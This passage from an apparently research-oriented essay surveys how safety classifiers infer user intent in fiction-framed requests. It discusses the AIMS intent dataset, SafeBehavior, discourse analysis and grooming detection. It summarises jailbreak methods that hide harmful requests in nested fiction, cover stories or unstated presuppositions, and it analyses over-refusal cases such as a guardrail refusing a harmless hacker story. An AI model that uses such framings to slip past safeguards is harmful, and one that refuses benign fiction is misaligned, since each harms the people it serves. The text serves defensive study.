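Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation for scores like these in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. They argue that such tests mostly measure how well a model parses a story and keeps track of its changing facts. In their method, a model first translates the story into a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening a container or telling somebody something. An ordinary program then carries out the actions in order, rejects impossible ones, and records the state of the world after each. Finally, the model answers the question using that record. The record wouldn't help much if reasoning about minds were the main difficulty.

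On a test of people moving around a household, GPT-4o scored 61% when it only reasoned aloud, 77% with the list of actions but not the program's record, and 88% with the full method. The human score was 82.5%. The gain was largest on questions about goals. GPT-4o had answered 85% of questions about beliefs correctly but only 44% of those about goals, and with the record it answered 86% of the goal questions correctly. This suggests that StorySim's goal questions may also be hard partly because they require keeping track of events.

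There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, the program records which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard. Tracking this is a large part of theory of mind, so the program is arguably doing some of the mind reading itself. Second, the method depends on a list of seven actions that Yi and colleagues wrote in advance. The list suits stories about people moving groceries between cupboards, but it doesn't include Daniel's anger at being left or a user's decision to make a clinic real.

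Models' mistakes on very short stories are further evidence that bookkeeping is not the whole explanation. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 500 questions about stories that average 93 words. In one story, a man throws a stick for his dog, and the dog finds an injured person in the bushes, where the man can't see them. The model has to choose what the man does next. The correct answer is that he looks for his dog, but some models answer that he calls an ambulance. People got 92% of the questions right, Claude 4.5 Opus 69% and GPT-5.4 only 61%. Guessing would get 50%. These models are newer than most of those in the other tests, though stronger ones have appeared since.

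A 93-word story has hardly anything to keep track of. Yang, Zhao and colleagues say the questions are hard because they never mention knowledge. GPT-5.4 gets 90% on an older set of simple stories about where things are. The older tests usually ask outright what a character thinks, which prompts the model to keep the character's knowledge separate from its own. A chat model writing Daniel's story gets no such hint, because nobody asks it who needs the clinic's opening days. This is a good argument for using a separate model only to answer that question.

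The same researchers also tested whether models can detect when a character acts on knowledge he couldn't have. This is close to paralepsis, where a narrator tells more than the viewpoint allows. Claude 4.5 Opus classified 68% of 1,000 stories correctly, compared with 76% for people. Since even careful readers misjudge about a quarter of these stories, a detector that relied on this cue would make many mistakes.

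### Whether understanding stories makes a model safer

A model that can't follow a story can't recognize a harmful purpose in it, and can't do much with a request to fill in the dangerous part of the plot. Better comprehension could therefore make a model safer, by helping it recognize harmful purposes, or less safe, by helping it fulfill such requests. Some people think the second effect is larger.

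The most specific version of that claim comes from Wilson's blog post *The Fictional Framing Problem*, which describes about 300 evaluations of six models. Wilson reports that on requests with a fictional frame, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.56 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.92, where 1 means that the response served the user's real interests without any harm. Wilson's explanation is that Opus reasons further into the story before it pulls back, whereas Haiku recognizes the underlying request and refuses.

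Wilson's results are only weak evidence. The evaluations were divided among six models and ten kinds of prompt, an average of five for each combination. GPT-4o-mini rated each response on seven dimensions, none of which directly measured compliance or measured how well the model had understood the story. If Opus engages with the story and then pulls back, as Wilson supposes, it may have lost points for a long and ambiguous refusal. Wilson describes the results as directional and says they aren't publishable findings.

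Wilson's other results don't fit a simple trade-off between capability and safety. Claude Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, also resisted fictional requests, and the lowest score in the study, a zero, went to Llama 3.3 70B, which is weaker than Opus. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that refuses anything resembling a dangerous story would do well on this test without understanding the plot. Bisconti and colleagues suspected something similar of the models that resisted their folktale attacks. Newer image models complete more hateful picture stories than older ones, but they differ from the older models in many ways besides comprehension.

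A better experiment would change how well a model understands a story without changing anything else. Yi and colleagues have shown one way to do this. Researchers could give the same model the same harmful story twice, once alone and once with an accurate record of what each character knows and wants. If the model complied more often when given the record, better comprehension would be making it less safe. Researchers would also have to run the comparison on innocent stories, because a record that made the model refuse both kinds more often would only have made it more cautious.

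### A character's aim and a user's aim

Tests about characters have answer keys because a novelist decided beforehand what her heroine wants, or a program set which room Bob walked into. There is no such key for what the user wants, and the story can't show it directly. Daniel clearly wants to find the woman from the first turn, but that would be true whether the user is a novelist or a stalker.

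A safeguard that doesn't distinguish a character's intent from the author's would get worse as its reading comprehension improved. If it became better at recognizing that Daniel is stalking someone, it would flag the novelist who invented him with more confidence.

Some of the skill carries over, because a user's turns are actions too, and people reveal their aims by what they do. In one error that Yi and colleagues examined, a woman opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. The model inferred that she was looking for chips, when the natural conclusion is that she wasn't. The same reasoning can help clear a user of suspicion if they accept an invented timetable for the clinic and happily go on with the story.

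To test how well models judge users' purposes, researchers need texts whose writers' purposes they already know. The fake hotel reviews that Brei and colleagues set aside are a simple example, because the collection records which reviewers were lying. An equivalent for fiction would pair stories requested by working writers with nearly identical stories requested by volunteers who had been told to extract a particular piece of information. A model would have to tell the two kinds apart, and knowing what the characters want wouldn't help it.

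## Classifying the intent behind a single request

Most safety classifiers directly label a request as safe or harmful. An *intent classifier* first generates a sentence describing what the user is trying to get, then labels the request.

Suppose a user sends Daniel's whole story as one message and asks for an ending that uses the real clinic and the physiotherapist's real working days. If a classifier outputs only the label "safe," readers can't tell whether it missed the question about working days or detected it and classified it as harmless. They can tell if the classifier also states the user's intent. If it gives the intent as "get an ending for a story about a breakup," it misread the request. If it gives "find out when a named woman is at work" and still labels the message safe, it identified the request correctly but misjudged the harm. A classifier can also reach the right label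 from a wrong reading, which a count of correct labels doesn't show.

All this assumes that the label depends on the stated intent, which isn't guaranteed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that guard models trained to reason before answering have often reached a verdict before they write any reasoning, so the reasoning only justifies it. A small classifier that wrote no reasoning performed about as well as a much larger one that did. Training on written reasoning could still improve a model's verdicts, even if the reasoning it writes later doesn't change them. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model built on that idea. It is trained on 811,897 samples that include written reasoning and labels for intent, risk category and safety verdict, but in use it gives only the labels.

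Stating a single intent also doesn't show how uncertain that interpretation is. ARBITER, the guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes out both a safe and an unsafe interpretation of a prompt before weighing them. This seems to suit Daniel's story better, since it has two coherent readings, though the model still has to pick one.

### Intents written by people

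Ferrao and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of this middle step, for which they built a data set called AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety). Its prompts come from a large collection released with *WildGuard* (2024), a guard model. Three small classifiers estimated how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and the researchers kept those with an average estimate between 0.35 and 0.65. Of the prompts they kept, 70% are labeled adversarial in the original collection. This method finds prompts that confuse small classifiers, some of which may be clear to a person.

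Six university students then wrote one sentence about what each user wanted. They were told to rely only on the prompt and to describe the goal rather than the disguise. They also rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The students produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, annotating 225 of the prompts more than once. The median annotation took 57 seconds.

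Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, a request for an insult aimed at someone with a hairy back was rated completely harmful. A role-play about becoming a master poisoner's apprentice was rated probably safe, which seems fair.

To compare the written intents, Ferrao and colleagues used a program that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. Intents that different students wrote for the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62, while intents written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 0.50 against the students' versions. The researchers conclude that simply asking a model for the intent doesn't reliably recover it. The gap is some evidence for this, but part of it may be a difference in style, since the students all followed the same guidelines. The measure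 can also miss what matters most for safety, because two sentences can be nearly identical except for one dangerous detail.

### Four ways to train on intents

Ferrao and colleagues used AIMS in four training methods. The simplest was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce the human-written intent followed by the label. They also trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the labels alone. On the two data sets they used to choose settings, the version trained with intents reached an F1 of 0.750, and the version trained without them reached 0.668. This is the study's cleanest evidence that intents help, because both versions were trained on the same prompts and labels.

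*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answer was always the human annotation. To get rejected ones, the researchers sampled several intents from the fine-tuned model, threw away the labels that came with them, and asked the model for a new label with each intent held fixed. They rejected two kinds of intent:

- **Label errors** are intents that lead the model to the wrong label. If people had labeled Daniel's message harmful, "get a story about a breakup," followed by "safe," would be one.
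- **Unfaithful intents** come with the right label but misstate what the user wants. "Get help burgling a clinic," followed by "harmful," would be one.

Another model, Gemma-3-27B, classified intents as faithful or unfaithful. On a sample of 100, its decisions about whether to reject an intent matched a domain expert's 74% of the time and a second person's 66% of the time. The two people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

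In *reasoning distillation*, a large model writes explanations and a smaller one learns to imitate them. The large model always received the correct label. In one version it explained only the label, in another it also predicted the intent, and in a third it received the human-written intent.

The last method, *GRPO*, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and training favors the attempts that earn more than the rest of their group. The reward is a product of four numbers:

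R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_intent

The format term runs from 0 for an unreadable answer to 1 for a clean one. The label term is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. The length term is 1 if the stated intent is between half and one and a half times as long as the human one, and 0.5 otherwise. Gemma-3-27B sets the intent term at 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how well the stated intent matches the human one. A clean answer with the right label and a suitable length therefore scores only 0.1 if its stated intent is unfaithful. An answer with the wrong label scores 0 even if it describes the user's goal perfectly, which is harsh when the label is debatable.

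### How much the intents helped

The table gives F1 scores on three of the five outside benchmarks that Ferrao and colleagues used, and the average over all five. WildGuardTest has many disguised requests, XSTest tests whether a classifier flags harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and ToxicChat comes from real conversations. The distilled model is Gemma-3-12B, and the others are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

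| Training | WildGuardTest | XSTest | ToxicChat | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.516 | 0.749 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.792 |
| DPO, label errors | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.812 |
| DPO, unfaithful intents | 0.851 | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.809 |
| Distillation, human intents | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.702 | 0.822 |
| GRPO, format and label reward | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
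| GRPO, full reward | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.743 | 0.836 |

The best result, 0.836, beat the strongest dedicated guard model in the comparison (0.809) and GPT-5.4 without special training (0.815). That result is impressive for a small model trained on 1,275 prompts, although GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models.

The intents' contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The DPO scores in the table come from the best of ten training runs, chosen on separate data. Across all ten runs, DPO averaged 0.795 with label errors and 0.786 with unfaithful intents, about the same as supervised fine-tuning alone.

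For distillation, Ferrao and colleagues report that training with intents won in 9 of 12 pairings of a large model with a small one. But they tested two versions with intents and only one without, so if a win means that either version with intents scored highest, chance alone would produce about eight wins. A controlled comparison is more convincing. Training on the original collection's labels gave 0.800, replacing them with the students' labels gave 0.811, and adding the students' intents gave 0.822, so about half of the gain came from better labels.

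GRPO scored 0.818 with only the format and label rewards and 0.836 with all four. Both versions had to state an intent, so the difference measures the combined effect of rewarding good intents and adding the length term. The experiment doesn't separate the two. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.807–0.830 and 0.824–0.847, overlap slightly. They come from bootstrapping, which normally captures chance in the choice of test prompts but not differences between training runs. The gain is probably real, but another pair of runs could show a noticeably smaller one.

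Rewarding faithful intents seems to have helped mostly with harmless requests that sound bad, which is the more important result for detecting harmful intent in stories. The full reward raised the score on XSTest from 0.904 to 0.958 and on ToxicChat from 0.685 to 0.743, but the score on WildGuardTest, which includes disguised requests, fell slightly.

### Cover stories

Ferrao and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned model's errors. Harmful prompts labeled safe made up 69% of its errors on WildGuardTest and 64% on held-out AIMS prompts. In many of these cases, the stated intent repeated the cover story. One prompt was a request for a chemistry professor's account of making an invented substance that resembles a deadly toxin. The fine-tuned model's stated intent mentioned a hypothetical substance but not the toxin, and it labeled the prompt safe. The version trained with DPO on label errors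 named the toxin and labeled the prompt harmful. The middle step is useful here because a reader can compare the first model's stated intent with the prompt and see what is missing.

Another example in the same group is a request for a steamy story about two police officers. The fine-tuned model didn't mention the sexual content and labeled the request safe, while the GRPO model mentioned it and labeled the request harmful, which matched the benchmark. But the user wants the story itself and isn't hiding another purpose. The benchmark counts the request as harmful because it's sexual. Success on prompts like this shows that a classifier can identify the content of a story, which is easier than finding a purpose behind it.

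On ToxicChat, the fine-tuned model made slightly more false alarms than misses. When one user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities, the fine-tuned model and the GRPO model described the intent in almost the same words, but the fine-tuned model labeled the request "harmful" and the GRPO model labeled it "safe." GRPO corrected 71 false alarms on ToxicChat, and in six of them the two models' descriptions of the intent overlapped heavily. In those six cases, the fine-tuned model described the intent correctly but labeled the request harmful because it contained an alarming word.

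Between 66% and 73% of the fine-tuned model's errors, depending on the data set, were corrected by at least one of three other classifiers (two DPO versions and GRPO). These figures overstate the improvement because they pool the three classifiers' successes and leave out any new errors they made. One error that all three failed to correct involved a supposed civil engineer's request for help demolishing a large old structure. The annotators had judged it harmful, but every model described it as a request for a demolition guide, which isn't obviously wrong. Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models*, found more generally that rewording a harmful request as narrative can still mislead guardrails that read intent.

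### What human disagreement does to the scores

The students often disagreed about harm. On prompts that several of them had labeled, their agreement was κ = 0.55. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

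where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If about half of the labels are "harmful," pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 means that two students agreed on 77.5% of the prompts.

The students' 77.5% agreement rate limits the accuracy that any classifier can be shown to have. A perfect classifier would always give the label most people would choose. If all the prompts are equally hard, each student gives that label with some probability p, and two students agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.775 makes p about 0.87, so the perfect classifier would match one student's labels 87% of the time. If instead 55% of the prompts are obvious and people split evenly on the rest, two students would still agree 77.5% of the time, but the perfect classifier would also score only 77.5%. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases.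 AIMS's own test prompts have one annotation each, so a score of 95% on them would more likely reflect luck or the students' personal habits than better judgment.

A classifier can still agree with people more than they agree with each other. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, two noisy annotators had an F1 of 0.58 against each other, while a model trained on their labels averaged 0.67 against them, because it learned the pattern rather than the noise. Adding annotators also helps, but only if the disagreement is noise. If all the prompts are equally hard, using the majority label of three students would raise the perfect classifier's score from 87% to about 95%. A third label would not help on prompts where people are evenly split.

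Disagreement among annotators can also give good and bad classifiers similar scores. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compared AI models with radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labeled. On spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists reached an F1 of 0.98 and Gemini 3 reached 0.76 when all five labelers agreed. When the labelers split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and Gemini 3 stayed at 0.75, so the weaker performer looked slightly better. They recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. Researchers can't do this with AIMS, because every prompt with several annotations went into the training set.

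Ferrao and colleagues say that moderate agreement is to be expected on borderline prompts. But three annotators also reached a kappa of 0.55 on the prompts in *WildGuard*'s test set, which nobody had selected for being borderline. The two kappas were calculated slightly differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but judging harm from a prompt seems hard in general.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why people disagree about safety: they misunderstand the task, the policy is vague, or they hold different values. Better instructions help with misunderstandings and clearer rules help with vague policies, but different values require a decision about whose views should count. A clearer policy might settle the disagreement over the insult about the hairy back. It wouldn't settle the one over Daniel's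 message, because the annotators don't know whether the woman exists, and adding a hundred more annotators wouldn't change that.

### SafeBehavior and the hacker story

When a user's purpose stays unclear, a safeguard can draft a reply and assess it along with the prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that labels for prompts and labels for models' replies agreed only about half the time, so a prompt's label is often a poor guide to the reply.

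*SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two checks. A chat model first judges the intent of a request and refuses if it is clearly harmful. Otherwise, the model drafts a reply and gives it a risk score from 0 to 1. It sends the reply if the score is below 0.3, refuses if it is above 0.7, and rewrites the reply if it is in between. The published instructions allow only five scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so in practice the model rewrites only replies with a score of exactly 0.5. That may be one reason why changing the thresholds made little difference in the researchers' tests.

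They tested the system on two small models against five kinds of attack. Four kinds never succeeded, and the fifth succeeded 5% of the time against one model and 8% against the other. One of those four hides a request in nested fiction, and it had succeeded 74% of the time against one of the models without a defense. An older defense that only analyzes intent also cut that rate to zero, so the system's extra steps weren't needed against that attack, but they helped against others. Averaged over the five attacks, the success rate was 6% with the intent check alone, 3% with the reply check alone, and close to zero with both.

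Zhao and colleagues report no false alarms on 150 borderline but permissible prompts written by GPT-3. This was an easy test, since all seven rival defenses flagged 8% of the prompts or fewer, and several flagged none. A defense with an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 2% could also produce no false alarms in 150 prompts. Results on such prompts are also weak evidence about how the defense would handle requests from working novelists.

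One of their published examples is the opening of a science fiction story. Kael, a hacker in a city under totalitarian rule, wants to expose the government's secrets and is about to begin an operation. The intent check classified the request as borderline. The reply check then classified it as harmful, with a score of 1, so the system refused. The listed evidence was that Kael is a notorious hacker preparing an operation and that he wants to reveal secrets in a city under surveillance.

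This verdict was wrong, judging by the text. Both pieces of evidence are facts about the plot. The passage contains no hacking method and no request for one, and the system's own summary describes the story only as likely to lead to intrusion tactics. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 is for content that is clearly harmful, deceptive or against policy, and 0.5 is for unclear cases. This case fits 0.5 much better. Another of their examples, about a developer in a similar dystopia who builds an app that secretly tracks everyone, scored 0.5, and nothing in the two summaries explains why the hacker story scored so much higher. The system appears to have counted Kael's aims as evidence against the user.

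A better argument for refusing is that the passage still contained an empty slot for a further request. A novelist would be unlikely to leave one there, so it suggests that somebody was preparing an attack. But the system didn't list the slot as evidence, and the evidence it did list would apply to almost any thriller about a hacker, including one by an honest writer.

The reply check could have handled both possibilities if it had been limited to the reply. The published analysis discusses Kael and his plans but identifies no passage in a reply that would help anyone break into a computer. The model could have written the scene, looked for such a passage, and refused only if it found one.

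## What discourse analysis can add

Zhao and colleagues' system treated Kael's plans as evidence against the user because it didn't separate what the story described from what the user was doing by sending it. Linguists have studied that difference for decades in *discourse analysis*, which examines how sentences combine into a text that does something, such as persuading a reader or making a request. The ideas from the field that seem most useful for finding distributed intent are speech acts, Grice's maxims and rhetorical structure theory. They are good at explaining why a request looks suspicious, but there is much less evidence that they help a program detect suspicious requests.

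### Speech acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning and asking, which are called *speech acts*. John Searle later sorted them into five classes: stating something, trying to get somebody to do something (a *directive*), committing oneself, expressing a feeling, and changing a state of affairs, as in a declaration of war. The form of a sentence often doesn't match the act it is used for. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) gives the example of "the ice is thin," which sounds like a description but is a warning if children are about to walk on the ice.

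If Daniel threatens the woman who left him, the threat is his and not the user's. The user's speech acts are the requests around the story. In the first five turns, the user asks the assistant to write or change something, but in the sixth, the user asks for a fact about the world. A plot summary could easily omit that switch, but a list of the user's speech acts would show it.

Searle's classes are too broad for this purpose. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) examined 2,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. About 98% were directives, a class that includes both "write a scene" and "which days does she work?" A narrower label for information-seeking questions would separate the two. But about a third of the directives were such questions, so asking one is little evidence of harmful intent.

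Leaving a request unstated is also normal. Among prompts that gave the chatbot a task, the share that only implied what it should do rose from 37% in 2023 to 52% in 2025. For example, someone who pastes in an essay without instructions usually wants comments on it. Part of the rise comes from later turns, which rely on earlier ones, but the share also rose among opening prompts, from 32% to 45%. These figures are approximate because people may share unusual conversations more often than dull ones. Even so, a detector that treated an unstated task as concealment would flag a large share of ordinary requests.

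Lying is a further difficulty. According to *Did they answer?* (2021), speech act theory didn't originally consider insincere speakers, so the study has people label what an utterance does separately from what the speaker seems to intend. A safeguard would need to separate the two as well, because "I'm checking a fact for my novel" is the same speech act whether or not the novel exists.

### More detail than the story needs

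In 1975, the philosopher H. P. Grice proposed that people in a conversation normally cooperate. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) quotes his principle, which asks speakers to fit their contributions to "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange." Grice divided the principle into maxims of four kinds:

- **Quantity:** say as much as the purpose requires and no more.
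- **Quality:** don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

When a speaker openly breaks a maxim, listeners look for a reason, and the conclusion they reach is called an *implicature*. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) gives the example of someone who is asked whether he finished a report and answers that he had a really busy weekend. The answer isn't directly relevant, so the listener concludes that he didn't finish.

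The maxim of quantity is the most useful one for Daniel's story. His last scene needs only a plausible day. A user who asks which days a real physiotherapist works is asking for more than the stated purpose requires, which is evidence of another purpose.

Strictly speaking, this isn't an implicature, because people who implicate something want their listeners to work it out, and a stalker doesn't. Research on the maxims often leaves such cases out. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), for example, studies AI agents that all want to cooperate, so it sets aside deliberate violations meant to hide meaning.

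Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people send stories like Daniel's, and that 100 of them are stalkers and the rest are writers. If 90% of the stalkers and 5% of the writers ask for real working days, then 90 stalkers and 4,995 writers ask. Asking raises the odds that a sender is a stalker 18-fold, but more than 98% of the people who ask are still writers. The question is therefore enough reason to withhold the timetable, but not to accuse anyone.

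A detector would also have to judge which inferences the context supports, and models have often been bad at this. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) gave models an everyday question, a short description of the situation and five possible implied meanings. They used each question in several situations, so models couldn't work out the answer from the wording alone. On 400 hard cases, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. The test favors people, because Arai and Ren kept only cases on which at least four of five annotators agreed, and chose the hard ones partly because models and people disagreed on them. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

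The kind of mistake models made in Arai and Ren's study matters more here than their scores. The models repeatedly read hostility into an isolated negative detail. In one case, a confident older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries whether to carry some of them. People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean, "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Prompts that told models to be charitable, or guided their reasoning, helped small models but made little difference to larger ones. A detector with this bias would tend to wrongly flag crime fiction, which is full of negative details.

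### A tree of relations

Mann and Thompson developed *rhetorical structure theory* (RST) in the 1980s to explain what makes a text coherent. An analyst divides the text into pieces called *spans* and joins neighboring spans into a tree. In most pairs, one span is the *nucleus*, which carries the main point, and the other is the *satellite*, which supports it. Each join has a label such as background, elaboration or purpose.

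Suppose the user puts the main parts of Daniel's story into a single message. One reasonable tree has two nuclei of equal rank, each with its satellites indented below it:

- Write the scene in which Daniel finds her. (nucleus)
  - She left him, and he has been searching for her.
    - She is a physiotherapist at a clinic in his old town. (elaboration)
- Find out which days she really works there. (nucleus)
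  - The ending should be accurate. (purpose)

The scene would make little sense without the background and the elaboration, but it doesn't depend on the request for her working days in this way. The request heads its own branch. Only the purpose clause connects it to the ending, and without that clause it is just a question about where a woman will be.

An honest novelist's message would have the same tree. RST describes how a writer presents the parts of a text as fitting together, so a parser would label a false purpose clause the same way as a true one. The tree can show which span deserves a closer look, but someone then has to ask whether the stated purpose requires that span, which means applying the maxim of quantity again.

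Software can already draw such trees. In *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing* (2024), a parser built on a large language model beat the previous best results on three collections of texts. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) traced how a model handles discourse relations and found that about 0.2% of its connections were enough to reproduce most of this behavior. Connections identified using another theory's relations also worked for RST's, which suggests that models represent discourse relations in a general way.

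Conversations are harder to parse than essays. RST joins adjacent spans, but the motive in Daniel's first turn is far from the question in his sixth. A related theory, *segmented discourse representation theory*, uses a graph that can link distant utterances. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) had language models draw such graphs for dialogues, using 16 relations. Purpose isn't one of them, so a safeguard would need its own list of relations.

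### What a prompt leaves unsaid

A reader may also need information that isn't in the text. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk. *Explicit risk* comes from wording that shows harmful intent. *Implicit risk* comes from context that the prompt omits and the reader has to supply, such as world knowledge or social norms. One of the paper's examples is "brush teeth with laundry detergent," which contains no alarming word.

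Implicit risk differs from distributed intent. Chen and colleagues count the earlier turns of a conversation as explicit context because they appear in the text. Daniel's grievance is therefore explicit, and only the knowledge that a man with a grievance can use a woman's timetable to do harm is implicit.

To recover the missing context, they had models state a prompt's implicatures or its *presuppositions*, the assumptions that a speaker treats as settled. "On which days does she work there?" presupposes that she works there. The models gave sensible answers when told only which kind of inference to make. All three annotators judged the inference relevant in 48 of 50 presupposition cases and 49 of 50 implicature cases.

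The study then used these inferences to attack four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in tests of stereotypes, veiled hate speech and discriminatory computer code. The attack success rate averaged 78% with presuppositions and 67% with implicatures, compared with 18% to 23% for three other methods. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 the largest reasoning budget lowered the rate from 95% to 80% on stereotypes and from 88% to 82% on hate speech.

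These rates may be too high. Another language model judged whether each reply contained stereotypical, hateful or discriminatory content, and a reply could repeat a character's prejudice to explain it without endorsing it. The annotators checked whether the inferences were relevant, whether the stereotypes concerned the right group and whether they differed from one another, but not whether the replies did harm.

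Still, the gap between the methods is large, and it suggests that models can state an unsaid assumption without treating it as a reason to refuse. A guard model could state the assumption first and then consider it when judging the request. Chen and colleagues test no detector and leave such defenses to future work. They also leave out harms that depend more on literal content, so their rates provide little evidence about stories used to carry instructions.

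*ThinkingGuard* (2026) addresses the detection of implicit risk in pairs of images and text. It describes how models commonly miss a risk that has no explicit sign, or learn to treat every sensitive element as dangerous. In its data set, a combination of elements counts as risky only if the consequence would break a written safety rule. By that standard, neither a real clinic nor an angry character would be enough to make Daniel's story count as risky.

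### Speech acts as a warning signal

No published study appears to apply discourse parsing or speech act labels to hidden intent in requests to chatbots, so the uses described so far for Daniel's story are plausible but untested. Researchers have applied the same tools to related problems. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) classifies harms in model outputs, and *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (2025) cites earlier systems that used discourse structure to detect propaganda.

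The closest recent experiment studied arguments between people. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) tried to predict which online discussions would turn hostile. A language model labeled each sentence with speech acts from a list of 50, such as criticizing or disagreeing. A smaller model then learned to predict both the labels and the hostility, and after training it needed only the text to make predictions.

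The labels helped most where data was scarce. On GitHub, where programmers discuss software, the forecasting score rose from 58 to 67 out of 100, but on Wikipedia and Reddit it rose by only one or two points. A model trained on Wikipedia and tested on GitHub improved from 41 to 54. When trained on nearly 12,000 Reddit conversations, a model that used only the text did slightly better than one that used the labels. The benefit with scarce data could matter for stories with distributed intent, since labeled examples of them are rare.

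Speech acts are less promising for chatbot prompts, however. When Yuan and colleagues grouped their labels into five broad classes, the language model's labels agreed almost perfectly with people's (κ = 0.88). But almost every chatbot prompt is a directive, one of those five classes. The detailed labels would give more information about a prompt, but agreement on them was only moderate (κ = 0.53). Yuan and colleagues also warn that errors in the labels may have kept their model from learning to recognize indirect or hidden intent. It may instead have used the labels as a compact summary of the conversation.

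### Grooming in chat logs

Detecting online grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, is the longest-running test of whether software can infer a purpose from a whole conversation. Predators often begin with small talk and personal questions, so the early messages look harmless.

Entrants in PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* competition had two tasks, to find the predators in a large set of chat logs and to find the lines that best showed what they were doing. According to *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017), the test data contained 155,128 conversations among more than 218,000 users, only 254 of whom were predators. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) reports that most entrants judged conversations first and then combined the results for each user.

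The best score was 0.93 for finding predators and 0.48 for finding the grooming lines. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the first measure favored precision and the second favored recall. One team's paper, *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, adds that entrants had no guidelines on which messages counted as grooming. But the team that did best at finding the lines came only seventh at finding predators, so the two tasks seem to require different skills.

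A child needs the warning while the chat is still going on. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, couldn't measure early warning with the 2012 competition data because the organizers had cut the chats into short, unordered segments. They instead combined 497 complete predator chats with ordinary segments from the competition. The predator chats contain no real victims because adult volunteers had posed as children to help the police.

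Their detector reads the latest 50 messages each time a new one arrives and judges whether they look like grooming. It raises a warning when enough of its last ten judgments are positive. A higher threshold makes warnings more precise, but they come later and the detector misses more predators. To score this trade-off, Vogt and colleagues gave a warning after l messages the penalty

penalty(l) = −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

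The penalty is 0 for a warning after the first message and approaches 1 as the delay grows. The parameter p is set so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at message 90, by which time a typical predator chat contains about 20 grooming messages. *Speed* is 1 minus the median penalty, and the final score is F1 times speed. The best version had an F1 of 0.89 and a speed of 0.91, for a score of 0.81. Its median warning came after 18 messages, in chats that averaged more than 2,000.

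Those warnings often came before there was any evidence of grooming. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) used labels for individual messages and counted a warning as correct only if it came at a risky message. By this standard, the 2021 method had a precision of 0.047. Nearly half of its warnings in grooming chats came at messages unrelated to grooming, and another 29% came while the two people were exchanging personal information. An and colleagues trained a detector on the message labels and rewarded it for well-timed warnings. It reached a precision of 0.475 and still caught nearly all the predators, but it was slower, with a speed score of 0.57 compared with 0.69 for the 2021 method.

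Ignoring the timing of the warnings raises the older method's precision only to 0.215, far below the 0.82 that Vogt and colleagues reported. Much of that difference probably comes from the proportion of predatory chats in each test. About 11% of Vogt and colleagues' test segments were predatory, whereas An and colleagues tested on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones.

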